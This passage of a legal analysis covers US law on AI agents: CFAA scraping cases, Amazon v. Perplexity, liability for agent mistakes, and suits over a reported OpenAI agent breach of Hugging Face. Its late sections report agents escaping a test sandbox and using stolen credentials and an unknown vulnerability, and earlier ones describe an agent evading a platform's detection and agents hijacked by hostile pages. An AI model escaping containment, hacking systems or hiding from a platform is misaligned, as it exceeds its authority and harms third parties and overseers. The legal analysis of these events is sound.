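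The companies settled the following month, by which time hiQ had gone out of business. *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (Neuburger, 2022) explains that hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn, whether logged in or not. It also had to delete its software and data. hiQ conceded that its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages could support a CFAA claim. These were settlement terms, so they set no precedent.

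### Tools in the user's browser and visitors who are logged out

BrandTotal, another company that Meta sued, collected data through a browser extension that read pages users' own browsers had requested. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court declined to extend CFAA liability to an extension that passively collected data already sent to the user's computer.

The word "passive" is an important limit on the case, because a browser agent also opens pages and submits orders. The ruling still gave later defendants an argument that Power didn't have, since Power had operated its own service and connected it to Facebook.

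Meta's 2024 case against Bright Data, which collects and sells web data, was a contract dispute. Meta's terms prohibited collecting data by "automated means". Bright Data had once agreed to those terms because it kept Facebook and Instagram accounts for its own marketing (Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta v. Bright Data Ruling Has Important Implications for Webscraping Activities*). Meta argued that the terms covered everything Bright Data did on the two sites, whether or not it was logged in.

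Judge Edward Chen, who had also handled hiQ's case, ruled for Bright Data in January. He read Meta's terms as applying only to people using their accounts, and Courthouse News reported that Meta lacked adequate evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. This was one district judge's interpretation of Meta's wording, so another platform with different terms might do better. The ruling also doesn't help an agent that works inside its user's account.

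### Disputes over loss and circumvention since 2025

What counts toward the $5,000 threshold has become harder to predict. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit noted that *Van Buren* had described the relevant harms as technological, such as corrupted files, and that LinkedIn had alleged none. This is hard to reconcile with the Power Ventures decision, in which staff time was enough to meet the threshold, though the statute does list the cost of responding to an offence as a loss.

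The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites *Ryanair v. Booking.com* as one of several attempts to use the CFAA against comparison shopping. In 2024, Ryanair persuaded a Delaware jury that Booking.com had broken the law by obtaining flights through other companies that accessed the airline's website. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved the required $5,000 in losses.

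Some companies have turned to the copyright rule that Ticketmaster used. Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-collection companies in October 2025, alleging that they had bypassed Google's defences to take Reddit posts from its search results. Google sued one of the three, SerpApi, that December. The rule appeals to platforms because it has no $5,000 threshold and can apply to public pages, where *hiQ* makes a hacking claim difficult.

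The Digital Millennium Copyright Act's rule against circumvention requires a real barrier. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt file. The judge compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) still lists the Act among the laws that website owners might use when the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't help them.

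### A linked agent on WhatsApp

Four differences explain most of these outcomes:

| What differs | Better for the defendant | Better for the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The information | Anyone can view it, as in *hiQ* | It is behind a login, as in Power Ventures |
| Permission | The user agrees and the platform hasn't objected directly | The platform has told the defendant to stop |
| The machine | The user's browser makes the request, as with BrandTotal | The defendant's own service connects to the platform |
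| The law | The platform relies on the CFAA | The platform relies on terms the defendant accepted |

Suppose WhatsApp objects to the agent that asked a supplier to change a delivery. The user linked the agent to a personal account and runs it with OpenClaw on a home computer.

Some of the answers are fairly clear, at least in the Ninth Circuit. *hiQ* doesn't protect the agent, because the chats are private. Until WhatsApp objects directly, a hacking claim against the user looks weak, because the user approved the device and breaking WhatsApp's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA.

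After WhatsApp objects, the law is much less certain. *Power Ventures* suggests that a letter addressed to the user would end the permission. But Power was an outside company, whereas the user has a working account and can read the same chats in the official app. If WhatsApp closes the account, the user has clearly lost permission to use it. If WhatsApp leaves the account open and objects only to the software, a court would have to decide whether access can be unauthorized through one program while it is allowed through another, which is close to the question that *Van Buren* left open.

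WhatsApp's case would be even harder to make if it had sent only an automatic warning about unofficial clients. Such a warning is less personal than Facebook's letter, and the Power Ventures judges expressly avoided deciding whether a standard notice can revoke permission after a breach of the terms. Logging out the device without an explanation resembles Facebook's IP address block, which was not enough by itself. WhatsApp would have a stronger case if it told the user exactly what it forbade.

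Where the agent runs also matters. Here the user's own computer connects to WhatsApp. A company that hosts the agent, holds the device's keys and connects from its own servers looks more like Power. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit distinguished both Power Ventures and BrandTotal because Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The court has not ruled on a hosted agent that uses a messaging account.

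California's computer crime law might reach further than the CFAA. The Electronic Frontier Foundation notes that the law defines access to include instructing or communicating with a computer, as well as entering it. That wording seems to fit a hosted agent better than the CFAA's, though courts often reach the same result under both laws, as they did with Power.

WhatsApp would have serious difficulty proving the required $5,000 in losses in a suit against one user. Its staff would have to spend an extraordinary amount of time on a single agent to reach that threshold, and a court that insisted on technological harm might not count that time at all. A company hosting thousands of agents could much more easily cause losses above the threshold. A trespass claim would face a similar difficulty, since an agent that answers a few messages does no visible harm to WhatsApp's servers.

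WhatsApp's best claim is breach of contract. The user accepted its terms when opening the account, and the Bright Data ruling doesn't protect the user because the agent works while logged in. WhatsApp would gain little by suing the user, though, because it can close the account without going to court. The agent's maker may never have accepted the terms, unless its staff used WhatsApp accounts to test the software. WhatsApp could still accuse the maker of inducing users to break their contracts, a claim Meta also brought against Bright Data.

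Facebook v. Power Ventures required permission from the user and the platform, but not from the friends whose details Power collected. People who write to a user with a linked agent are in the same position as those friends, so their consent would not decide whether the agent's access was lawful. The supplier has no part in this test.

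## Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon tried to apply the Power Ventures ruling to an AI agent. It told Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon's store and sued when Perplexity did not. A federal judge in San Francisco sided with Amazon in March 2026. In August the Ninth Circuit reversed the decision, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

### Warnings, blocks and a lawsuit

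Amazon's complaint goes back to November 2024, before Perplexity released Comet. According to Amazon, Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" tool was then placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself, including some with Prime, Amazon's paid membership. Retail Insight Network reports that Amazon first detected Comet in its store in August 2025 and notified Perplexity. Amazon says Perplexity responded by releasing new versions of the browser to avoid detection.

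On 31 October, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, telling it to stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", to identify its agents openly, and to respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in the store.

The accusation about Chrome, which concerns Comet's user-agent string, is weaker than it sounds. Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and several other Chromium-based browsers also send Chrome's string. Amazon's complaint that Perplexity refused to mark the assistant's requests is stronger.

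Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, seeking damages and an order against the Comet assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that this was Amazon's first lawsuit against an AI company over shopping agents. According to CX Dive, Amazon also alleged that Comet put customers' data at risk and kept them from finding the best prices.

Perplexity replied on its blog the same day, arguing that Amazon should welcome easier shopping but was "more interested in serving you ads" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Perplexity also compared the assistant to an employee and said Amazon didn't believe in its customers' "right to hire labor".

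The remark about advertising has some merit. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to FashionUnited's *US judge bans AI bot from shopping on Amazon*. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that Amazon was also developing its own AI shopping tools, including Rufus and "Buy For Me". These interests gave Amazon a second reason to want Comet off its site, though they don't make its worries about security insincere.

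### An injunction that never took effect

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She thought the question was close but concluded that Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes her decision as extending Power Ventures to AI agents.

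The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems, and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way and certify that it had done so, as eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* explains. Chesney refused to suspend the injunction during an appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to do so.

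Two Ninth Circuit judges, Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay, agreed to pause the injunction, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on Tuesday 17 March that the injunction would have taken effect that day. Because of the pause, Perplexity never had to withdraw the assistant.

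On appeal, Perplexity argued that its computers had never contacted Amazon's, and that any intention to open a protected page, such as the checkout, belonged to the user who had asked for the purchase. In its reply brief, summarised in MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026), it added that a company doesn't intentionally access a shop's servers just by building a browser that responds automatically to users' prompts.

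Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the hacking laws. It argued that Perplexity's servers played an active role because they sent the assistant instructions for what to do inside customers' accounts. Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) reports that one judge at the 11 June hearing seemed more troubled by the "unintended consequences" that might follow from a win for Amazon, given that Congress had passed the law decades before AI agents became common.

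### Who entered Amazon's computers

The Ninth Circuit ruled on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, No. 26-1444. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion for a panel that also included Eric Tung and John Hinderaker, according to SCC Online (2026).

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, so they had to decide whether the assistant, Perplexity or the user had entered Amazon's.

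They ruled out the assistant because "whoever" means a person. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the definition they relied on, which counts both individuals and companies as persons.

Under that definition, the "tool" argument can't clear Perplexity by itself. A burglar who uses a drill is still guilty, even though the drill isn't a person. The judges therefore needed a separate reason to treat the assistant as the user's tool rather than Perplexity's.

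The Ninth Circuit judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon "with the help of the Assistant", because Comet is designed so that only the browser on the user's computer contacts Amazon's servers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains their reasoning.

The judges knew that Perplexity does more than supply software. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes them as saying that the assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers". But they didn't think that sending instructions amounts to entering.

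That is a natural reading of "enter". If someone guides a friend through a building by phone and chooses every turn, only the friend has gone inside. But the person on the phone may still bear much of the blame for what happens there. The judges left that possibility open by ruling only on access.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had accessed Amazon illegally, a prosecutor might argue that the user who sent the assistant there had helped commit a crime. The judges didn't want to create that risk for ordinary shoppers through what they called a "novel interpretation" of an anti-hacking law.

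### The older cases and California's law

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit normally can't overrule an earlier panel, so the judges had to explain why Power Ventures didn't decide the case. Power's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's computer. Ropes & Gray also point out that the Power Ventures judges had concentrated on authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that Power accessed Facebook's servers.

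Under this explanation, Power Ventures still applies to companies that connect from their own servers. When a company's software runs on the user's computer, a letter from the platform withdrawing permission now matters much less under the CFAA, because the platform must first show that the company itself accessed the platform's computers.

The BrandTotal case was easier to fit in. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that Comet's assistant is much more active than BrandTotal's browser extension, but gave more weight to the fact that neither company's servers communicated with the platform's.

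Amazon had also sued under California's computer crime law, which defines access more broadly. The judges held that the question is still who is "accessing or causing the access", and they answered it the same way. This is probably the weakest part of the reasoning. When the assistant gets an instruction from Perplexity's servers to open a product page, the browser requests that page from Amazon, so Perplexity arguably caused the request even if it didn't send it.

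### Weighing the harm

A court deciding on a preliminary injunction also asks what harm each side would suffer before trial, and what would serve the public. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. Cooley reports that the judges found the evidence for this weak and abstract, and were not persuaded by Amazon's concerns about cybersecurity.

On the other side, Perplexity had invested heavily in a product that an injunction would have forced it to withdraw from the country's largest online shop. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling* says the judges counted this as a significant hardship. They also thought an injunction would reduce consumers' choice and hold back a new technology.

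Amazon's security argument might be stronger at trial if the company can point to an incident in its own store. The attacks that Shapira and colleagues demonstrated on other agents show only a general risk.

The ruling is also provisional because the judges found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far, and a trial could produce different evidence. However, their interpretation of "access" binds the federal trial courts in the Ninth Circuit.

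### Amazon's best case: nobody asked for Amazon

Later in August, Amazon asked for a new hearing before 11 of the Ninth Circuit's judges. Its petition contained its best argument, which MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes. In Amazon's example, a user types only "order paper towels". Perplexity's AI decides to buy them from Amazon and tells the assistant to go there, use the saved login and click through the pages of the user's account. Amazon argues that because the user never chose to visit Amazon, it makes little sense to say the user accessed the site.

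The CFAA covers only intentional access. If the user didn't intend to enter Amazon and Perplexity didn't enter it at all, then nobody intentionally accessed Amazon, even though an order was placed on the user's account. Perplexity could reply that the user had logged in to Amazon in Comet and must have expected the assistant to shop there. That reply is reasonable in the paper towel example, but it would be less convincing if the assistant had gone to a site the user had forgotten about, or if a hostile web page had sent it there.

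More broadly, Amazon wanted to decide which software could access the customer addresses and order histories it keeps behind a login, especially software that can be hijacked or can spend money by mistake. It described agents as "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive" and, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, called Comet "uniquely reckless".

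The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the petition. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the association's objection that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an agent "answers for what its agent does". The association also thought the judges had overlooked evidence of how much control Perplexity has over the assistant.

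A win for Amazon wouldn't have removed much of the uncertainty that the association rightly points out. Chesney's injunction depended on whether Amazon had given permission, and it didn't settle who pays when an agent with permission orders the wrong thing.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit again rejected Amazon's attempt to block Perplexity, leaving the August ruling in place (*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, MediaPost, 11 September 2026).

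### The case for user choice

Several groups with no stake in Perplexity's sales had asked the Ninth Circuit to rule against Amazon. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI were among those that joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The judges closely followed the brief's technical account and said it described the system "most clearly".

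EFF argues that the people who operate a tool are the ones who access a website with it. Its lawyers, who advise programmers, say the risk of a CFAA claim comes up often, even for programmers who only build tools that let other people visit websites in new ways. A large company can scare off a small developer by threatening such a claim, whether or not the claim would succeed.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Northern California branch and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed another brief supporting Perplexity, ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Their main concern was journalism and research. Jake Karr, a lawyer at the institute, said after the ruling that computer crime laws shouldn't punish "tools that automate a user's access to their own information" (Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s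 AI Agents*).

Suppose researchers want to know which political advertisements a social network shows to different people. They could ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records the ads in their own feeds. If a letter from the network were enough to make the extension's access illegal despite the volunteers' consent, the network could use a criminal law to block research it disliked. The August ruling makes that threat much weaker when the extension runs on the volunteers' computers.

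This argument is strong on the CFAA but weaker on shopping agents. Recording what is already on a volunteer's screen is very different from placing orders, and a rule could protect recording without protecting ordering. The ruling also doesn't entitle anyone to access. A network can still block the extension or enforce its terms against the volunteers.

Perplexity's comparison with hiring an employee has a similar limit. People may send an assistant to a shop, but the shop can ask who the assistant is and refuse to serve them. Amazon asked for roughly the same ability. The user-choice argument explains why sending the assistant shouldn't count as hacking, but it doesn't justify making the assistant unrecognisable to the shop.

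### Moving the browser to a data centre

The judges stressed that they were ruling on the assistant as Perplexity had built it, so their ruling might not apply to a different design. Suppose Perplexity ran Comet's browser on its own server and the user watched the pages on a laptop. The request for printer ink, the choice of cartridge and the order would all be the same.

If Perplexity's machine contacted Amazon and presented the user's login cookie, the judges' main reason for clearing Perplexity would no longer apply. The assistant would still be a tool, but it would run on the equipment of Perplexity, a company that the statute treats as a person. Power Ventures would be a close precedent, since Power also connected from its own systems after the platform had told it to stop. Amazon would still have to prove the $5,000 loss, but its letter of 31 October would again be strong evidence that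 Perplexity had no authorization.

Perplexity would have a decent reply in the Cablevision case, which the law professor Eric Goldman mentions in his comments on McCarthy's article. Cablevision recorded television programmes for its customers on remote equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By that logic, a user who sends a remote browser to Amazon does the accessing, wherever the browser is. But Cablevision was a copyright case, and a recorder only carries out the user's command. The analogy therefore works better when the user picks a particular cartridge than when the user asks for paper towels and leaves the agent to choose them.

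The rule of lenity would also help Perplexity. If its remote browser accessed Amazon illegally, the user who gave it the task could still be accused of helping.

A court dealing with a remote agent would have to look at who controls the requests as well as where they come from. Many people browse through a virtual private network (VPN), which passes their traffic through another company's servers. Amazon then receives their requests from the VPN company's machine, but hardly anyone would say that the VPN company was the one shopping, because the user still chooses every click. Cooley notes that the result could be different if the agent maker had more control, or if its servers contacted the shop's directly.

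The table applies this reasoning to four arrangements. The Ninth Circuit has ruled only on the first, so the other answers are predictions.

| Arrangement | Whose machine contacts Amazon | Who chooses the clicks | Who probably "accesses" Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet on the user's laptop | The user's | Perplexity's AI, following the user's request | The user |
| The same assistant with its browser on Perplexity's server | Perplexity's | Perplexity's AI, following the user's request | Unsettled, with a good argument that Perplexity does |
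| OpenClaw on a server that the user rents | The hosting company's | The user's copy of OpenClaw, with a vendor's model | Probably the user, who set up and runs the program |
| An ordinary browser through a VPN | The VPN company's | The user | The user |

Who is liable for an order of ink could depend on where the browser runs. There is some justification for this distinction, because a company that holds thousands of people's logins can do more damage, though it may seem arbitrary when the order is the same.

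After August, an agent maker that wants to avoid CFAA liability has a good reason to run the browser on the user's laptop rather than in a data centre. Wilson Sonsini advise operators of agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. This incentive is bad for accountability, because a browser in a data centre is easier to recognise and can leave a better record.

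More autonomy might also change the result, even for an agent that runs on a laptop. A user could tell an agent to keep the office stocked with supplies, then leave it for months to choose the shop, the product and the day. The agent still couldn't be a "person" under the ruling, but a court might decide that its maker had taken over so many of the decisions that the user was no longer the one doing the accessing. Goldman expects courts to examine what agent makers do for their users and to hold a maker responsible if it does too much, though nobody has yet defined that limit.

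### Contract law and Meta's Muse

The case then returned to Chesney's court, where Amazon's hacking claims are still pending. ZwillGen notes that the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had met the $5,000 threshold. The judges also did not address a separate fraud provision of the CFAA, which Amazon hadn't pressed on appeal, according to HaystackID.

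On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit by telling the judges something "its own servers contradicted" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon proves that Perplexity's servers contacted its own, Chesney could find that Perplexity accessed the store and still follow the August ruling, because that ruling was based on the understanding that they had not.

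Amazon had opened a second dispute the evening before, when it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the store's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' logins. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it uses them from secure storage. Both statements can be true, since Meta could store a password that the model never reads. If Muse also uses the stored logins from Meta's servers, it is more like the browser in the data centre than like Comet, and the August ruling may not protect it.

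Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which it said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits an agent that presents Amazon as one of the shops in its own service. It suits a browser less well, because a browser's user is already an Amazon customer, logged in to an account there.

Constantin says the block and the amended complaint both rely on contract law. The Ninth Circuit had said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access "via private terms of service for its users". Since 4 March 2026, Amazon's terms have required AI agents to identify themselves, so a user whose agent does not may be breaking them.

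Holding Perplexity liable for breach of contract is harder, because Amazon has to show that Perplexity itself accepted the terms. The allegations about "Buy with Pro" could help, since a company that managed Amazon accounts had presumably agreed to Amazon's conditions. Amazon could also argue that Perplexity wrongly interfered with Amazon's contracts with its customers by leading them to break the rules. Wilson Sonsini lists that claim among those the judges left open, along with claims for trespass to chattels and under the copyright rule against circumvention.

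Ticketmaster's case against RMG suggests that such claims can succeed. As Goldman understands it, RMG gave its software to ticket brokers, who ran it themselves with some continuing help from RMG. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, perhaps only the brokers accessed Ticketmaster's site, but Ticketmaster still obtained an injunction against RMG. RMG had also used the site itself and had software for getting past CAPTCHAs, and Amazon would need comparable facts about Perplexity.

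## Who answers for what the agent does

The Ninth Circuit decided only who had entered Amazon's computers. McCarthy quotes the judges as leaving open whether Perplexity "can avoid liability for the Assistant's actions" under other laws, including tort law. Tort law covers wrongs such as carelessness, and an injured person can sue under it without a contract with whoever caused the harm.

Suppose a user has linked OpenClaw to a personal WhatsApp account and asks it to post a new delivery time in a group chat. The agent also pastes in a friend's private message saying they were about to leave their job. The friend's manager is in the group and cancels the friend's $8,000 bonus.

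### What each party could owe the friend

To win a negligence claim in California, the friend would have to prove that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. The California Legislature's *AB 316*, an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, applies this test to both developers and users.

The user is the easiest to sue. They connected an account full of other people's messages and could have made the agent ask before posting. The claim would be stronger if the agent had mixed up chats before and the user had done nothing about it.

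The agent maker chose the default settings, so the friend could argue that a careful developer would have made the agent ask before copying text from one chat to another. OpenClaw's developers could reply that they offer such controls but the user didn't turn them on. A company that sells a hosted agent for personal accounts would have a harder time defending itself, because it runs the software and earns money from it.

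The model vendor is less directly involved. It received the text but had no particular reason to know that the friend's manager was in the group. The friend would have a better case against the vendor if the vendor knew that its model often confused conversations and still advertised it for this kind of work.

WhatsApp probably owes the friend nothing, since it delivered an encrypted message from a device the user had approved. Section 230, a federal law, also generally protects platforms from liability for what their users send.

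The friend never accepted anyone's terms, so they aren't bound by the limits on liability in those terms. But American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and privacy claims tend to require a deliberate intrusion or disclosure to the public at large. The friend could therefore recover nothing even after proving exactly what the agent did.

An unwanted purchase is simpler because the user and the shop have a contract. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If an agent orders ink for the wrong printer, the likely debts are:

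| Party | What it could owe |
|---|---|
| User | The price, to the shop, and perhaps the cost of returning the ink |
| Agent maker | Compensation to the user for a faulty product, within the limits set by its terms |
| Model vendor | Usually little, especially if only the agent maker bought access to the model |
| Platform | A refund to the user, if its returns policy or consumer law provides for one |

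An independent seller on Amazon's marketplace could also lose money on the return, although it never agreed to deal with an agent.

### The user's own exposure

The judges called Comet's assistant a tool, not a person, and treated the user as the one who accesses Amazon. In McCarthy's article, Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's users and whether Amazon could bring hacking claims against them. Those users would have a strong defense, since Amazon gave them their accounts and still allows them access.

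A claim for breach of Amazon's terms would be easier. The terms require agents to identify themselves, but a customer can't redesign Comet to do so. Contract liability doesn't usually depend on fault, so the customer could be in breach because of a decision Perplexity made. In practice, the bigger risk for the customer is that Amazon closes their account.

Goldman worries that if more websites set such conditions, people would have to check whether they may visit each site, and could face serious legal consequences by accident. He also asks why the law shouldn't support Amazon, which had stated its wishes clearly.

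A broader objection to making users responsible is that ordinary people can't supervise an agent. To know whether it had misread a page, they would have to read the page themselves, which is the work they wanted to avoid. Even Summer Yue, who works on AI safety, couldn't stop her agent when she tried from her phone.

Most people also cannot insure against the agent's mistakes. Household liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so it is unlikely to pay for a leaked message. A user has no way to estimate how often the agent will go wrong, whereas a company running thousands of agents can measure this and spread the cost of mistakes across its customers.

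If agent makers paid for all the harm their agents cause, users would have less reason to be careful, and only the user decides whether to connect a personal inbox. It seems fairer for users to answer for the accounts they connect and the safeguards they turn off, and for agent makers to answer for mistakes that a reasonable user couldn't have noticed or prevented.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a stricter rule, under which whoever deploys a model would be liable as if they had taken its actions themselves. Where liability depends on intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. In the proposal's examples, the company running the model is responsible even when it uses another company's hardware or model.

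This would spare victims from having to prove that a company was careless. But in the case of the leaked message, it could make a model vendor pay for harm caused by an agent whose accounts and approval settings the user chose. The vendor might respond by charging careful users for the mistakes of careless ones, or by refusing to serve agents connected to personal accounts.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

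Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The bill's supporters could point to a real attempt at this argument. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. When he asked for the money, the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02. The committee's staff knew of no case in which such a defence had succeeded, so the law is mostly preventive.

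TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that it would also stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about how an AI behaved. According to another California Legislature analysis, amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the point. The final text lets defendants argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the bill's signing in October.

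In the leaked-message case, the section would apply to the user, the agent maker and the model vendor, but not to WhatsApp, which did not develop, modify or use the agent. The user could still blame an instruction hidden in a delivery note, and the agent maker could point out that the user had turned off approvals. The friend would still have to prove every part of the claim.

Suppose a jury found the user 60% at fault and the agent maker 40%. For financial losses, California generally lets an injured person collect the whole sum from either, and whoever pays can then seek a contribution from the other. If the agent maker were a volunteer project with no money, the user could end up paying all $8,000.

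### When nobody invited the agent

Unlike the users in these examples, who let the agent into their own accounts, nobody at Hugging Face had invited the OpenAI agents that broke in during July 2026. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. OpenAI said its AI had escaped an isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

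OpenAI built the model and set the agents their task, so it was the model vendor, the agent maker and effectively the user, with no separate customer to blame. The legal disputes are therefore mostly about what OpenAI knew and should have foreseen.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI that month for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* notes that the demands were not a lawsuit and that OpenAI had not agreed to either of them.

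Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, was the first to sue OpenAI. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites CNBC's report that the case appeared to be the first public one seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. California's attorney general followed with a suit in November.

| | LASST, 29 September | California, 16 November |
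|---|---|---|
| Main legal theory | OpenAI broke the state's hacking law, which made its business practices unlawful | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful and its testing was a public nuisance |
| Harm alleged | LASST had to divert staff time to the incident | The public faces danger and the cost of protecting itself |
| Allegation about fault | OpenAI caused the access knowingly or through wilful blindness | OpenAI could have foreseen the attack |
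| What the plaintiff wants | A court order against unauthorised access, and legal fees | A court order, civil penalties, and repayment or surrender of gains |

LASST's complaint relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. But under California's hacking law, LASST has to prove that someone "knowingly" accessed a computer or caused the access. OpenAI could accept responsibility for its agents and still argue that nobody at the company knew they would break in.

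LASST argues that OpenAI's staff knew or chose not to know, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The sequence of events may be the most helpful evidence for this. The complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), draws on OpenAI's own report and one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It alleges that agents reached the internet by 26 May through an internal software tool. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, and the agents attacked on 10 and 11 July.

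Resuming the tests looks much worse if OpenAI's staff understood why the tool was compromised. The complaint also cites METR's finding that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". It is unsettled whether a court would treat an agent's reasoning as its developer's knowledge.

LASST may also have trouble using section 1714.46, which concerns harm "to the plaintiff", because the break-in was at Hugging Face. LASST's own loss is the dozens of staff hours it says it spent briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that diverted staff time can give an organisation the right to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but that ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI's agents caused LASST's loss.

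A federal hacking charge looks unlikely. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general view that the CFAA doesn't fit, because it requires intentional access and no person decided to break in. Robert Morris was convicted under the same law for his 1988 internet worm although he hadn't intended the damage, but he had deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's computers. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the customers clearly wanted an agent to shop for them, and the companies disputed who had accessed Amazon's store. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were plainly OpenAI's, but it is unclear whether anyone intended the access.

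The state's theory depends less on OpenAI's intent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

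California wants $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so the total could depend on what the court counts as a violation. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges about 17,600 actions by the agents against Hugging Face. Penalties would total $44 million if the court counted each action, but $200,000 if it counted 80 losses of control instead.

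OpenAI says LASST's case is "completely without merit" and that California is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has found that OpenAI broke the law in either case.

A user's agent can also act without the consent of others it affects. The OpenClaw agent working for a gym member cancelled a stranger's reservation, which neither the gym nor the stranger had agreed to. Section 1714.46 would stop the member from arguing that the agent had acted alone. The stranger would still have to show that the member had been careless, and a lost place on a waiting list would hardly justify a lawsuit.

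### When a user should be allowed to delegate

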